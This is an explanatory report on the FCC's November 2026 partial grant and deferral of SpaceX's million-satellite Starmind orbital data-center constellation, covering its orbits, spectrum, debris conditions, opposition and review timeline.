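# The FCC's November 2026 Authorization of SpaceX's Starmind Satellites: Its Terms and the Review Behind It

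## What is Starmind, and why does a communications regulator decide on it?

Starmind is a planned network of up to one million solar-powered satellites that would carry processors for artificial intelligence. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, asked for permission to build it in January 2026 under the name "SpaceX Orbital Data Center system". The company adopted the name Starmind in June, according to *Another 'Star' is born* (Wall, 2026). The request went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates communications by radio, wire and satellite. On 25 November 2026, the FCC issued a 14-page decision (the November order) that granted part of the request and left part undecided.

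Like a data center on the ground, an orbital data center receives requests, processes them and returns the results to users. Starmind satellites would use lasers to pass data to one another and to send results to Starlink, SpaceX's existing network of internet satellites, which would relay them to Earth. SpaceX's main argument for doing this in orbit is electricity. Its web page for the system, *Starmind*, describes satellites as the fastest way to add computing power now that new sources of electricity on the ground are hard to find. In its January application, quoted by Fortune (2026), SpaceX wrote of "the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" and called the system a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization". FCC staff explained in a footnote to their public notice that this phrase means a hypothetical civilization that can use the whole energy output of its star.

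Starmind is still a plan. Commentators on Mondaq, a site for legal analysis, cautioned that the industry has not yet proved that orbital data centers are feasible. SpaceX does not expect to make the satellites in quantity before late 2027.

### The satellite

SpaceX calls its first model AI1. The Miami Herald quoted Musk describing it as mostly solar cells and a radiator with some laser links, and saying it would be simpler to build than a Starlink satellite. A satellite can only shed heat by radiating it from a surface, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. AI1 would pump liquid through its radiator in redundant loops, with shielding against micrometeoroids, according to Quartz (2026). SpaceX considers cooling by radiation an advantage because it eliminates the chillers and cooling towers that a data center on the ground uses.

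On its web page, SpaceX lists an average of 120 kilowatts for computing on AI1 and a peak of 150, which makes it a small data center. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) described the plan in October, with each satellite carrying one rack of Nvidia hardware, a cabinet with 72 graphics processors. SpaceX wants so many satellites because a large facility on the ground holds a great many such racks.

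Press reports of the November order, such as Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026), often give the satellite's size as 70 to 75 meters. That figure is the wingspan, measured between the tips of the outstretched solar arrays, and the body is far smaller. SpaceX itself gave the 70-meter span, along with a height of 20 meters, in a June 2026 video and on its web page. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) compares the span to that of a Boeing 747-8, which is slightly narrower. The 75-meter figure is less well sourced. It appears as "over 75 m" in a post on X about the growth of SpaceX's satellites, to which Musk replied around the start of October. According to Jin, Musk's reply gave a figure for power, more than 250 kilowatts of solar arrays per satellite, while the span came from the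 original post.

Neither length comes from the technical details SpaceX gave the FCC when the agency asked for more information. In a letter of 29 May, SpaceX (2026) listed a mass of 3,000 kg and a total area of 800 square meters, of which the body and radiator make up 100. That leaves about 700 square meters of solar array, which would average 10 meters deep if the span is 70 meters, so the letter is at least compatible with the publicity. Area and mass are more useful than length for licensing because they largely determine how likely a satellite is to hit something and how quickly the upper atmosphere drags it down once it stops working.

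The design is still changing. SpaceX's page gives a ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton, which doesn't fit well with 150 kilowatts and three tons, and the October power figures are well above those from June. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that on 1 December Nvidia announced a new computing platform that will go into the satellites. SpaceX has also told the FCC that it will use different versions of the hardware at different altitudes. AI1 is best read as a description of the first satellites, since the last ones will probably be quite different.

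### Why sun-synchronous orbit

Most satellites in low orbit pass through the Earth's shadow on every trip around the planet. A solar-powered satellite must either stop working there or carry heavy batteries. A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of the time in shadow.

Left alone, a satellite's orbit would keep the same orientation in space while the Earth travels around the Sun, so over a year sunlight would strike it from every side. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and the extra pull of the bulge slowly turns the orbit. If the orbit tilts slightly past the poles, it turns eastward, and at the right tilt it turns just under one degree a day. The Sun's direction from the Earth shifts at the same rate, so the orbit keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year. The right tilt grows with altitude because the effect of the bulge weakens with distance. In SpaceX's plan, it is 97.7 degrees for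 satellites near 575 km and 99.4 degrees for those near 985 km.

A fixed angle to the Sun does not guarantee constant sunlight. Many satellites that photograph the Earth use sun-synchronous orbits that cross the equator in mid-morning, and they pass through darkness on every lap. The kind that suits Starmind is the orbit Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, calls "dawn-dusk". A satellite in this orbit crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time, so it stays above the line between day and night, with the Sun always off to one side. Satellites in the higher orbits of this kind would be in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time, according to SpaceNews' *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*.

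Only about half of Starmind's satellites would work this way. The layout SpaceX sent the FCC in May divides them almost evenly between sun-synchronous shells and shells tilted at 30 degrees to the equator. (A shell is a band of altitude, with a given tilt, in which a group of satellites may operate.) Satellites in the 30-degree shells would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX intends the sun-synchronous satellites to do work that needs steady computing and the others to handle peaks in demand.

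### Why the FCC decides

No single US agency licenses everything a company does in orbit. But anyone outside the federal government has long needed a license from the FCC to transmit by radio, and a satellite operator needs radio to command its spacecraft. The FCC has built on that requirement by making applicants for frequencies also state how many satellites they want, which orbits they will use, how they will avoid collisions, and what will happen to each satellite at the end of its life. The license then binds the operator on these matters too.

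SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to the January application, is largely a table of the FCC's questions and the company's answers. Very little of it concerns communications. The FCC asks, for example, whether the chance that a satellite will hit a large object over its lifetime is below 1 in 1,000, and whether the satellite will re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing its mission.

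Unlike most satellite systems, Starmind would hardly use radio, so the FCC's authority over its million satellites rests on a backup link that SpaceX hopes almost never to use. Lasers would carry the traffic, and laser links need no frequency license. SpaceX asked for radio frequencies mainly for backup telemetry, tracking and command (TT&C), the links an operator uses to check a satellite's condition, locate it and send it instructions. The May letter described them as "cold backup only", for satellites whose laser equipment has a problem, and said that no satellites would be transmitting by radio in normal operation. SpaceX also asked to use the frequencies on an unprotected, non-interference basis, which means it must not cause harmful interference to authorized users and must accept any interference from them.

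The FCC's role can seem odd both to those who want less review and to those who want more. SpaceX argued that Starmind's limited use of radio justified lighter treatment, because a system that claims no priority over frequencies does not keep anyone else out of them. The American Astronomical Society wants the FCC to weigh the effect of satellites on telescopes because, in a statement that Smith quotes, it sees no "other licensing agency that can take these concerns into account". The FCC replied in the November order that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction.

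Two other bodies are involved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and re-entries in the United States. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, maintains the international register of satellite frequencies and the rules countries follow to coordinate their use.

### How the FCC handles a satellite application

The FCC has seats for five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They vote on rules and some individual cases, and leave much of the rest to staff offices called bureaus. The Space Bureau handles satellites. When it decides a case itself, it acts under delegated authority from the commissioners, and its decision gets a number that begins with "DA". The November order is DA 26-1273, so staff issued it without a vote of the commissioners.

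SpaceX's application included a narrative, the technical attachment, a set of waiver requests, and a standard electronic form called Schedule S, which covers orbits and radio beams. If the bureau finds an application complete enough to consider, it accepts the application for filing and invites responses, which implies nothing about the outcome. The bureau accepted SpaceX's application in a public notice, the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

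Anyone may then comment. A party with a stake in the application may also file a petition to deny, a more formal request that the FCC refuse it, and must support the petition with specific facts. Amazon's satellite business and Viasat, a satellite internet company, each filed a petition to deny against Starmind. NASA and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, sent comments. The applicant may respond, and SpaceX answered the petitions and comments together in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

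A waiver is permission not to follow a rule in a particular case. Under a test from *WAIT Radio v. FCC*, a 1969 court decision that SpaceX cited in its *Waiver Requests*, special circumstances must justify the exception, and the exception must serve the public interest better than strictly applying the rule would. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive, among other things, its milestones, the dates by which an operator must have specified numbers of satellites working in their assigned orbits.

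The FCC can usually do more than approve or refuse an application. It can attach conditions, which are duties or limits that the operator accepts along with the license. SpaceX itself proposed that the FCC approve all million satellites at once, on the condition that the company later file the missing debris information for those above 600 km. The FCC can also grant part of an application and defer the rest, which leaves the deferred part pending. It did this in January 2026, when it authorized 7,500 more second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000, and deferred SpaceX's request for the rest. The November order does the same on a much larger scale.

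### How large a million is

In March 2026 SpaceX said it operated over 10,000 satellites, the largest constellation in the world. At full size, Starmind would be about 100 times as large as Starlink was when Musk confirmed the plan in June (The News International, *Elon Musk reveals 'Starmind', SpaceX's planned AI satellite megaconstellation*, 2026). Its satellites would be in addition to the 42,000 that SpaceX eventually wants for Starlink.

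One million satellites is the maximum, and SpaceX may launch far fewer. Based on SpaceX's own figures, a million satellites of the kind described in the May letter would weigh three million tons. At 120 kilowatts each, they would supply 120 gigawatts for computing, about the output of 120 large nuclear reactors. Jin mentions estimates of 30 to 50 satellites per flight of Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX intends to use. At that rate, the full system would take between 20,000 and 33,000 launches, not counting replacements.

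## What exactly did the FCC authorize, and what did it hold back?

The November order authorizes SpaceX to deploy and operate up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km. For now, the company can use only the part of that range below 600 km, where it plans to put few of the satellites.

EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes the order's heading as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions". SpaceX can act now on what the Space Bureau granted and does not have to reapply for what the bureau deferred.

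A table on the first page of the order lists the shells where the satellites may operate. Numbered conditions set out SpaceX's duties, including the deadline for the first satellite (Condition 10). SpaceX must report to the FCC every January and July on how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed.

The license lasts 15 years. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, that period begins only when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is operating successfully. The deployment deadlines are fixed dates, so an earlier start would leave less time between the final deadline and the license's expiry. If the first satellite begins operating in 2028, the license will expire in 2043, three years after the full constellation is due, unless the FCC renews it. If SpaceX waits until the last permitted day in 2033, it can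 operate until 2048.

The FCC gave SpaceX some of its requests in full and narrowed others:

| What SpaceX asked for | What it has after the November order |
|---|---|
| Up to one million satellites | Yes, as a ceiling |
| Altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km | Six shells between 500 and 1,002 km |
| Approval of every satellite before the debris plan for the higher ones is complete | Two shells open; four closed until SpaceX files for a license modification with a final debris plan |
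| Permission to leave some retired satellites in space | No decision yet |
| Radio downlink at 18.3–19.3 GHz | 18.8–19.3 GHz, for backup and emergencies only |
| Radio uplink at 28.6–29.1 GHz | The full range, for backup and emergencies only |
| Exemption from deployment milestones | Four milestones, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Exemption from the surety bond (money an operator can lose if it fails to deploy) | No bond |

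### Two open shells and four closed ones

The authorization does not cover the whole altitude range. In its February notice, the FCC described SpaceX's proposed shells as up to 50 km thick. Six shells of that size would cover at most 300 of the 502 km between the floor and the ceiling, and the rest would stay off limits to Starmind. One gap lies between the lower and upper groups of shells, because nothing in the table falls between 600 and 686 km.

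| Shells | Altitude | Tilt to the equator | Can SpaceX deploy there now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower two | Within 500–600 km | 30 degrees, or 97.4 to 97.8 if sun-synchronous | Yes |
| Upper four | Within 686–1,002 km | 30 degrees, or 98.1 to 99.5 if sun-synchronous | No |

The sun-synchronous tilts in this table follow from the altitudes.

An operator has to keep to its authorized orbital shells even while moving satellites between them. So when the FCC approved lower shells for some Starlink satellites in January, it had to add that SpaceX could keep operating the satellites in their old shells while lowering them.

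The four upper shells are closed because the FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that SpaceX must file for a license modification containing its final plan before deploying any higher. This is close to SpaceX's proposal to supply the missing debris information later. But the FCC can normally refuse a modification request or attach further conditions to it, so the requirement gives the agency more control than a promise to submit documents would.

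In the deferred request, SpaceX asks for the option to retire some of the higher satellites by moving them into disposal orbits, where they would stay, or by sending them into orbit around the Sun. The Space Bureau has not decided whether to allow either, and it would not have to if SpaceX's final debris plan brings every satellite back into the atmosphere. If the plan relies on disposal orbits, SpaceX would have to justify using them before launching any of the satellites concerned.

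How many satellites SpaceX can launch today depends partly on whether each shell has its own limit. Smith, in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, describes the table as a list of permitted altitudes and inclinations, and neither Smith nor GeekRadar mentions a maximum for any shell. SpaceX had also asked the FCC to excuse it from describing its orbital planes on the standard application form. A plane is a ring along which satellites follow one another, and an applicant normally states how many planes it will use and how many satellites will go in each. Without those numbers, the FCC would have less to base a limit on.

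If the order sets no separate limit for each shell, it lets SpaceX divide the million satellites among the shells as it likes and put far more in the two lower shells than it has planned. That seems unlikely to work in practice, because the FCC accepted a debris plan for the satellites SpaceX described, and a much denser layout would change the collision risk that plan is based on.

SpaceX plans to put nearly all the satellites above 600 km, according to *Starmind: licensed, not proven* (Canales, 2026). Canales is an analyst who used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the application. Under the current plan, then, the permission SpaceX can use today covers a small fraction of the total. It is enough for the first satellites and probably for a sizeable early fleet. But if the lower shells hold less than a tenth of the total, SpaceX will need at least one of the upper shells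 to meet its November 2035 deadline for reaching 100,000 satellites.

Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, points out that the first Starmind satellites, in the lower shells, would fly just below Canadian satellites.

"Up to" one million also means that SpaceX may build fewer. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch them all. The last milestone calls for the full authorized constellation by November 2040, but this is a condition for keeping the license, which cannot force SpaceX to build satellites it no longer wants.

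### What the radio is for

Commands to Starmind's satellites would normally travel by laser, like the rest of the system's traffic. An instruction would go up to a Starlink satellite, cross by laser to a Starmind satellite, and perhaps pass through several more before reaching its destination. Reports on each satellite's condition would return the same way.

The beam in a laser link is so narrow that both satellites must track their own positions and hold steady while they point at each other across hundreds or thousands of kilometers. If a satellite starts to tumble or its laser equipment breaks, it can drop out of the network. Its operator then cannot command it to avoid another satellite or to lower its orbit while its thrusters still work.

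The radio is meant for this situation. A ground station would send commands directly to the satellite at 28.6–29.1 GHz. The satellite would reply at 18.8–19.3 GHz with data on its condition, and engineers could also use that signal to work out its position. A radio beam can be much wider than a laser beam, so the link can work even when the satellite is not pointed correctly. The operator might then restart the lasers and return the satellite to the network, or bring it down under control.

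Both ranges belong to the Ka band, a set of high frequencies that satellite internet companies use heavily. CircleID reports that SpaceX may use them only for backup and emergency TT&C and may not send routine data over them. Newsweek reports that SpaceX may also use radio to supplement the links between its satellites. CircleID's narrower account is more convincing because EconoTimes describes the same backup-only terms, and because one range is for transmissions from space to Earth and the other for transmissions from Earth to space, so neither provides for radio between two satellites.

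SpaceX originally asked for twice as much downlink spectrum. The February notice gives the range as 18.3–19.3 GHz both when describing the request and when listing the waivers, so a typing error is unlikely. The November range starts at 18.8 GHz. Either SpaceX gave up the lower half or the Space Bureau removed it. The change makes sense because the United States has long given geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, first claim on 18.3–18.8 GHz. Systems in lower orbits have first claim on 18.8–19.3 GHz and on the uplink range that SpaceX received. The change therefore keeps Starmind out of the frequencies where a geostationary operator such as Viasat has the strongest rights. SpaceX loses little, because a satellite needs far less bandwidth to report its condition than to carry internet traffic.

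### Why accept such weak rights?

Satellite operators usually want their frequencies protected from interference, because customers will not pay for a service that a competitor may disrupt, and investors will not finance one. The FCC often handles applications for low-orbit systems in processing rounds, considering several requests for the same frequencies together. Companies in the same round generally share the frequencies as equals, and companies from later rounds have to protect the earlier ones from interference.

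SpaceX asked to stay out of this system and ranks below everyone in it. It must coordinate with other operators that provide satellite service on these frequencies by exchanging technical details and agreeing on how to avoid disrupting each other. The duty covers future operators as well as existing ones, so Starmind will never gain seniority. Even a company first licensed in 2035 will have better rights to the frequencies than Starmind.

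If another operator documents harmful interference from Starmind, SpaceX must immediately stop the transmissions that cause it and keep them off until it has solved the problem. SpaceX has no competing right to continue them. FCC rules define harmful interference as interference that endangers a safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts an authorized service. A brief crackle on another operator's link would not qualify.

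Still, SpaceX gave up little by accepting weak radio rights, and doing so made the rest of the license easier to get. Customers' data travels by laser, so losing the radio link for a day would not interrupt their computing. Because SpaceX claimed no protected share of the frequencies, it could argue that the FCC had no reason to make it wait for a processing round. It also avoided the surety bond, which Canales reports is not required of systems outside a round under new FCC rules.

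The risk is to satellites that have lost their lasers and have only the radio left. SpaceX may have to switch off that radio just when it is trying to regain control of the satellite. This matters little if failures are rare and scattered, because SpaceX can wait until the satellite passes over another ground station or use a different part of the range. It would matter much more if a faulty software update disabled the lasers on thousands of satellites at once.

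### The interference dispute

Amazon and Viasat had reason to worry about interference because both provide internet service in the Ka band. Amazon objected through Kuiper Systems, the subsidiary that runs its satellite network, Amazon Leo. CircleID lists interference among the concerns that parties raised during the review, along with congestion, debris and the environment. The order records opposition from Kuiper, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. EconoTimes's description of that opposition mentions debris, collisions and astronomy but not interference, which suggests that interference was not the main dispute by the end.

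Starmind could interfere with another network in two ways. A SpaceX ground station transmitting to a Starmind satellite could also interfere with another company's satellite in the same direction. Or a Starmind satellite could transmit while passing between a customer's dish and the satellite the dish was receiving from. Both depend on satellites lining up, which would happen nearly all the time with a million satellites. If they were spread evenly around the Earth at 700 km, about 50,000 would be above the horizon at any one place. Other networks would be safe from interference only because almost none of the Starmind satellites would be transmitting.

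SpaceX's defense rested on that radio silence, which it had promised in its May letter. The promise is plausible, but its value depends on how often the lasers fail. If one satellite in a thousand needed its radio at a given moment, a full constellation would have 1,000 satellites using their radios, about 50 of them above any one horizon. Nobody can know the real failure rate until SpaceX has flown many of the satellites, but the early ones will give other operators some evidence while the fleet is still small.

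The Space Bureau denied the petitions from Amazon's Kuiper, Viasat and the astronomers, who had asked it to refuse the application. On interference, however, the conditions give Amazon and Viasat most of what they could reasonably want, given that the FCC was going to license the system anyway. The two companies do not have to prove in advance that Starmind will cause interference, because SpaceX must stop transmitting if it does.

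Other operators still have to notice the interference, trace it to Starmind and document it before the duty to shut down applies. That can be difficult when a disturbance lasts for seconds and the satellite responsible has moved on. SpaceX's records of when each backup transmitter was on would help a great deal, and the other companies can ask for them during coordination.

### Why the FCC found the grant in the public interest

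US law allows the FCC to grant a license only if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest, and the agency has a lot of freedom in deciding what meets that standard.

In its application, SpaceX argued that computing in orbit could ease the limits that electricity, land and cooling place on AI data centers. The FCC found that the project could attract investment and support American leadership in AI, according to EconoTimes. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said in a statement quoted by Newsweek that America was "leading the world into the era of super intelligence", and he called the decision a "bold new frontier" for computing infrastructure.

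The FCC credited Starmind with these benefits, all of which depend on SpaceX building the system and on orbital data centers being useful. But Canales reports that the agency said it was not its job to judge whether such data centers are commercially viable.

This can reasonably be defended, because regulators are poor at predicting which technologies will succeed, and a company spending its own money has good reason to find out. A license for a system that fails can do harm if it ties up frequencies that someone else could have used, which is one reason the FCC sets milestones. SpaceX claims no protected frequencies for Starmind, so if the system fails, other radio users will have lost very little.

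That defense is weaker for orbits. Satellites take up room and create collision risks whether or not they make money, and a project that ran out of funds halfway could leave many in orbit. The closed upper shells limit this danger for now.

Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. He counts about 145 Starship launches a year that US authorities have approved or cleared, while SpaceX says in its own securities filing that adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, its goal, will take thousands. Canales used to work for Viasat, so he is not a neutral observer, but the gap is large and the higher figure is SpaceX's own. Authorities could approve more launches over the 14 years before the last milestone, so his count is a better guide to the next few years than to 2040. If he is right, Starmind will bring only a small part of the investment and computing power that the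 FCC had in mind and of the crowding that opponents fear.

In July 2026 the FCC's three commissioners approved a broad set of new rules for licensing satellites, which the FCC (2026) presented as removing unnecessary requirements and improving safety in space. The changes include clearer criteria for when an application serves the public interest. It is not clear whether the Space Bureau relied on them for Starmind.

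Very little in the public-interest finding is specific to SpaceX. Any American company with a credible plan for computing in orbit could promise investment and a contribution to national leadership in AI. Carr praised Starmind together with "competitor constellations" in his announcement, and the FCC says it is still reviewing other proposals under its regular procedures. Because the agency accepted these benefits for a million satellites, it would find it hard to dismiss them when a rival asks for fewer.

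## How did the application get from filing to approval in ten months?

SpaceX filed its application on 30 January 2026 and received its license on 25 November, 299 days later. Most of the time saved came at the start, when the Space Bureau accepted the application within five days. After that, the case moved only a little faster than those of other large constellations, and SpaceX used part of the review to supply details missing from its application.

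| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | SpaceX files the application |
| 4 February | The Space Bureau accepts it and invites comments |
| 6 March | Comments and petitions to deny are due |
| 11 March | FCC Chairman Brendan Carr criticizes Amazon for filing petitions |
| 16 March | SpaceX answers its opponents |
| 23 March | Replies to SpaceX are due |
| 29 May | SpaceX answers questions from FCC staff |
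| July | Environmental groups ask for a pause; the FCC adopts new licensing rules |
| September | SpaceX contacts the FCC again, and one opponent responds |
| 25 November | The Space Bureau grants part of the application and defers part |

### What SpaceX asked for in January

SpaceX asked to put up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, in orbits either tilted 30 degrees to the equator or sun-synchronous. It would choose the exact altitudes later, keeping to shells no more than 50 km thick. The file number, SAT-LOA-20260108-00016, contains the date 8 January, so SpaceX had apparently opened the electronic file about three weeks before submitting the application.

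SpaceX gave almost no information about the satellites. The FCC asks applicants whether their spacecraft measure at least 10 cm in their smallest dimension, because it presumes that anything that large can be tracked from the ground. SpaceX answered in its technical attachment that its satellites would be larger than that, and gave no other figure for their size.

SpaceWar, a military space news site, published a hostile commentary listing much else that SpaceX left out of its application, including a deployment schedule, a satellite design, a launch rate, a power budget, and any estimate of cost or revenue. Some of this criticism is unfair, since the FCC does not license satellite companies based on their business plans and did not require SpaceX to submit one.

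The missing schedule matters more because SpaceX was also asking the FCC not to impose one. According to SpaceWar, Musk said at Davos in January that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within three years at the latest. If he believed that, a requirement to deploy half the system within six years should not have worried him much, although half the system would be 500,000 satellites.

SpaceX requested four waivers:

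- It wanted the FCC to consider the application outside a processing round.
- It wanted no deployment milestones.
- It wanted no surety bond.
- It wanted to leave parts of the Schedule S form incomplete or filled in with examples.

The last of these was mostly about software. SpaceX explained in its *Waiver Requests* that the form would accept only one fixed set of channels for each beam, although its satellites can vary theirs, and that an apparent error kept the company from entering any uplink channels. It also gave the FCC a sample of its orbital planes because there were too many possible combinations to enter.

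For the other waivers, SpaceX relied on its argument that Starmind would not keep anyone else out of the frequencies. It also cited rule changes that the FCC had proposed in October 2025 but not yet adopted. Under that proposal, a system outside a processing round would not have to post a bond or meet milestones. SpaceX was in effect asking the FCC to apply the proposal to Starmind early.

SpaceX also needed a waiver of the five-year rule, which requires satellites that end their missions below 2,000 km to be brought down. It planned to leave some retired satellites in disposal orbits instead. SpaceX requested the waiver only in May, after FCC staff told it to.

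### Acceptance in five days

The Space Bureau seems to have applied a low standard when it accepted the application. When staff sent SpaceX their questions that spring, they wrote that the application was "missing certain orbital debris information required by the Commission's rules". They also asked for the altitude of each shell, the number of satellites in each orbital plane and how much fuel each satellite would keep for disposal.

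The bureau had therefore put off part of its completeness check until after the public had commented. This probably saved months, but anyone who wanted to object had to do so before SpaceX had said how heavy the satellites were or which altitudes it preferred. NASA also wrote, in a passage that SpaceX quoted in its March response, that it would need more information on the orbits and the deployment schedule to work out how to keep launch opportunities open.

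In its notice of 4 February, the FCC gave the public 30 days to comment or petition, SpaceX 10 days to answer, and the objectors 7 days to reply. This formal exchange took 47 of the case's 299 days.

The notice also classified the proceeding as "permit-but-disclose", which means anyone, including the applicant, may write to or meet with FCC staff if they put a copy or summary in the public file. The FCC normally bars private contact with its staff about a license application that someone has formally opposed. The classification let SpaceX add to its case long after the March deadlines and let its opponents respond.

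### Who took part

Amazon, Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and an individual, William Stewart, filed petitions to deny. Stewart filed his on 12 February, more than three weeks before the deadline. Blue Origin asked only that the license state that it gave SpaceX no rights to particular orbital shells.

WISPA, a trade association for internet providers, and Cambium Networks, which makes wireless equipment, filed comments expressing concern about interference with fixed microwave links on the ground. Orion Space Solutions, a space technology company, also commented on interference.

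Astronomers in several countries commented through the International Astronomical Union, Britain's Royal Astronomical Society and the European Southern Observatory. DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) called for an environmental review. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the long-term safety of space, also commented.

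Many more people sent informal comments. SpaceX acknowledged "a large number" and said it could not respond to each one. The only total, over 1,500, comes from Orbital Solar, a website about satellite projects. The site gives no source for the number and miscounts by a day how long the FCC took to accept the application, so the figure is best treated as rough.

In its response of 16 March, SpaceX thanked NASA for its constructive input and the astronomers for their thoughtful comments. It accused Amazon and Viasat of "fearmongering" and wrote that claims of interference from Amazon, Viasat and WISPA showed "a fundamental failure of reading comprehension". It also urged the FCC to ignore Viasat until the agency had canceled Viasat's licenses over a separate dispute about frequencies.

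At least three groups replied on 23 March. The American Astronomical Society disputed SpaceX's use of a brightness target that astronomers had designed for far fewer satellites. PEER's *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026) focused on whether environmental law applies to satellites.

The Center for Space Environmentalism, an advocacy group, argued that SpaceX had not dealt with the cumulative risks of so many satellites. It also complained that SpaceX had dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering". SpaceX had used that phrase about its competitors' collision estimates, but it also wrote that the groups asking for an environmental review did not even pretend to want a real one.

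### Carr's criticism of Amazon

Carr commented publicly before SpaceX's response was due. On 11 March, five days after Amazon petitioned against Starmind, he wrote on X that Amazon would miss a deployment milestone for its own network by roughly 1,000 satellites. He said Amazon should focus on that "rather than spending their time and resources filing petitions" against companies that were putting thousands of satellites in orbit. SpaceX quoted the post in a footnote to its response.

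Amazon's slow progress has no bearing on whether its arguments about Starmind were right. At most it is evidence of Amazon's motives, which were already obvious because it competes with SpaceX. Carr did not discuss the arguments in the part of the post that SpaceX quoted.

The Space Bureau's staff, not Carr, formally decided the case. But the bureau works under the chairman, and its staff would have known what he thought of the petition. The post doesn't prove that they had made up their minds by March. Still, the head of the agency was unwise to write it while the case was undecided, particularly because a company that misses a milestone depends on the FCC's leniency. Other companies with business before the agency could reasonably have concluded that opposing SpaceX would hurt them there.

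Carr was just as public about the result, calling it "a historic first" in a post on the day of the grant (quoted in Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites*, 2026).

### How the request changed

The 1,002 km ceiling first appeared in SpaceX's response of 16 March. A table in the response divided 998,240 satellites into four groups, the lowest starting at 686 km and the highest ending at 1,002 km. SpaceX called the table "representative" and, in the same document, still said the system would operate between 500 and 2,000 km, so the lower ceiling was only an illustration at that point.

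FCC staff then asked whether SpaceX wanted permission for that layout or something more flexible. SpaceX replied on 29 May that the March layout might not be final, and supplied an updated table with the same 1,002 km ceiling. In that letter it did not formally give up the altitudes above the ceiling, and it asked for flexibility in how it disposed of satellites operating as high as 2,000 km. The Space Bureau made the ceiling binding when it wrote the six shells into the November order.

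The more important change in May was that SpaceX added two groups of satellites between 550 and 585 km and said it would start there. The March table had nothing below 686 km. SpaceX also submitted collision estimates for the new groups, but not yet for the higher ones. The two shells that SpaceX can use today come from this addition. If SpaceX had kept the March layout, the bureau would have had no shells with a finished debris plan to clear for use, and SpaceX would probably have had to wait.

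The May table also gives a maximum for each group:

| Altitude in the May letter | Tilt | Most satellites in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 550–568 km | 26–32 degrees | 99,900 |
| 565–585 km | Sun-synchronous | 99,980 |
| 686–718 km | 30 degrees | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | Sun-synchronous | 244,860 |
| 946–978 km | 30 degrees | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | Sun-synchronous | 253,880 |

These maximums add up to 1,198,120, but SpaceX gives the total as one million, evidently to leave itself room to decide how to divide the satellites. Filling the four upper groups would leave only 1,760 satellites for the two lower ones, which can hold 199,880, nearly a fifth of the system. SpaceX could therefore reach the 100,000 satellites due by November 2035 using only the lower groups, provided the FCC accepts the May maximums and SpaceX is willing to keep that many satellites so low.

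The 97.2-degree tilt that SpaceX's letter gives for the sun-synchronous satellites at 707–744 km looks like a mistake, because it is about one degree too low for an orbit at that height to keep its angle to the Sun. The March table had a range that reached 98.2 degrees, which is about right, and the tilts in the November order start at 98.1 degrees. Someone must have caught the error in the six months between the letter and the order.

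The satellite's mass and area also entered the file on 29 May. In June, SpaceX's publicity revealed the 70-meter wingspan and the name Starmind, which the company had not used in its May letter. By September, the Center for Space Environmentalism was using the name in the heading of a filing.

SpaceX appears to have received all the downlink spectrum it requested. In its January technical attachment, it asked for only 18.8–19.3 GHz, and the FCC granted exactly that range in November. The grant looks like a cut because the FCC's February notice listed the requested range as 18.3–19.3 GHz, which is twice as wide. That discrepancy most likely came from an error by FCC staff or an inconsistency elsewhere in the application.

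### From July to September

On 8 July, opponents tried to stop the FCC from deciding the orbital data center applications one at a time. DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER asked the agency to study the environmental effects of all such systems together in their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). The groups also wanted the FCC to grant no licenses until it had finished, according to *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals* from Earthjustice, an environmental law organization that represents them.

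A study of this kind can take years, so the petition was in practice a request for a long delay. The groups argued that the law entitles them to a formal response within a reasonable time. The Space Bureau licensed Starmind 140 days after the groups filed, without the pause they had requested.

SpaceX contacted the FCC about the application again in September. Center for Space Environmentalism's *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026) is dated 22 September, six months after the last formal deadline and about two months before the grant. An ex parte communication is contact with a decision-maker outside the formal exchange of arguments, which the permit-but-disclose rules allowed here. The group could respond because it was still watching the file. The 1,500 or so people who had commented by March had no later deadline to prompt them to check for anything new to answer.

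### Did the new licensing rules apply?

SpaceX applied under Part 25, the FCC's satellite licensing rules. In July 2026, while the application was pending, the commissioners adopted the Space Modernization Order, which replaces those rules with a new Part 100.

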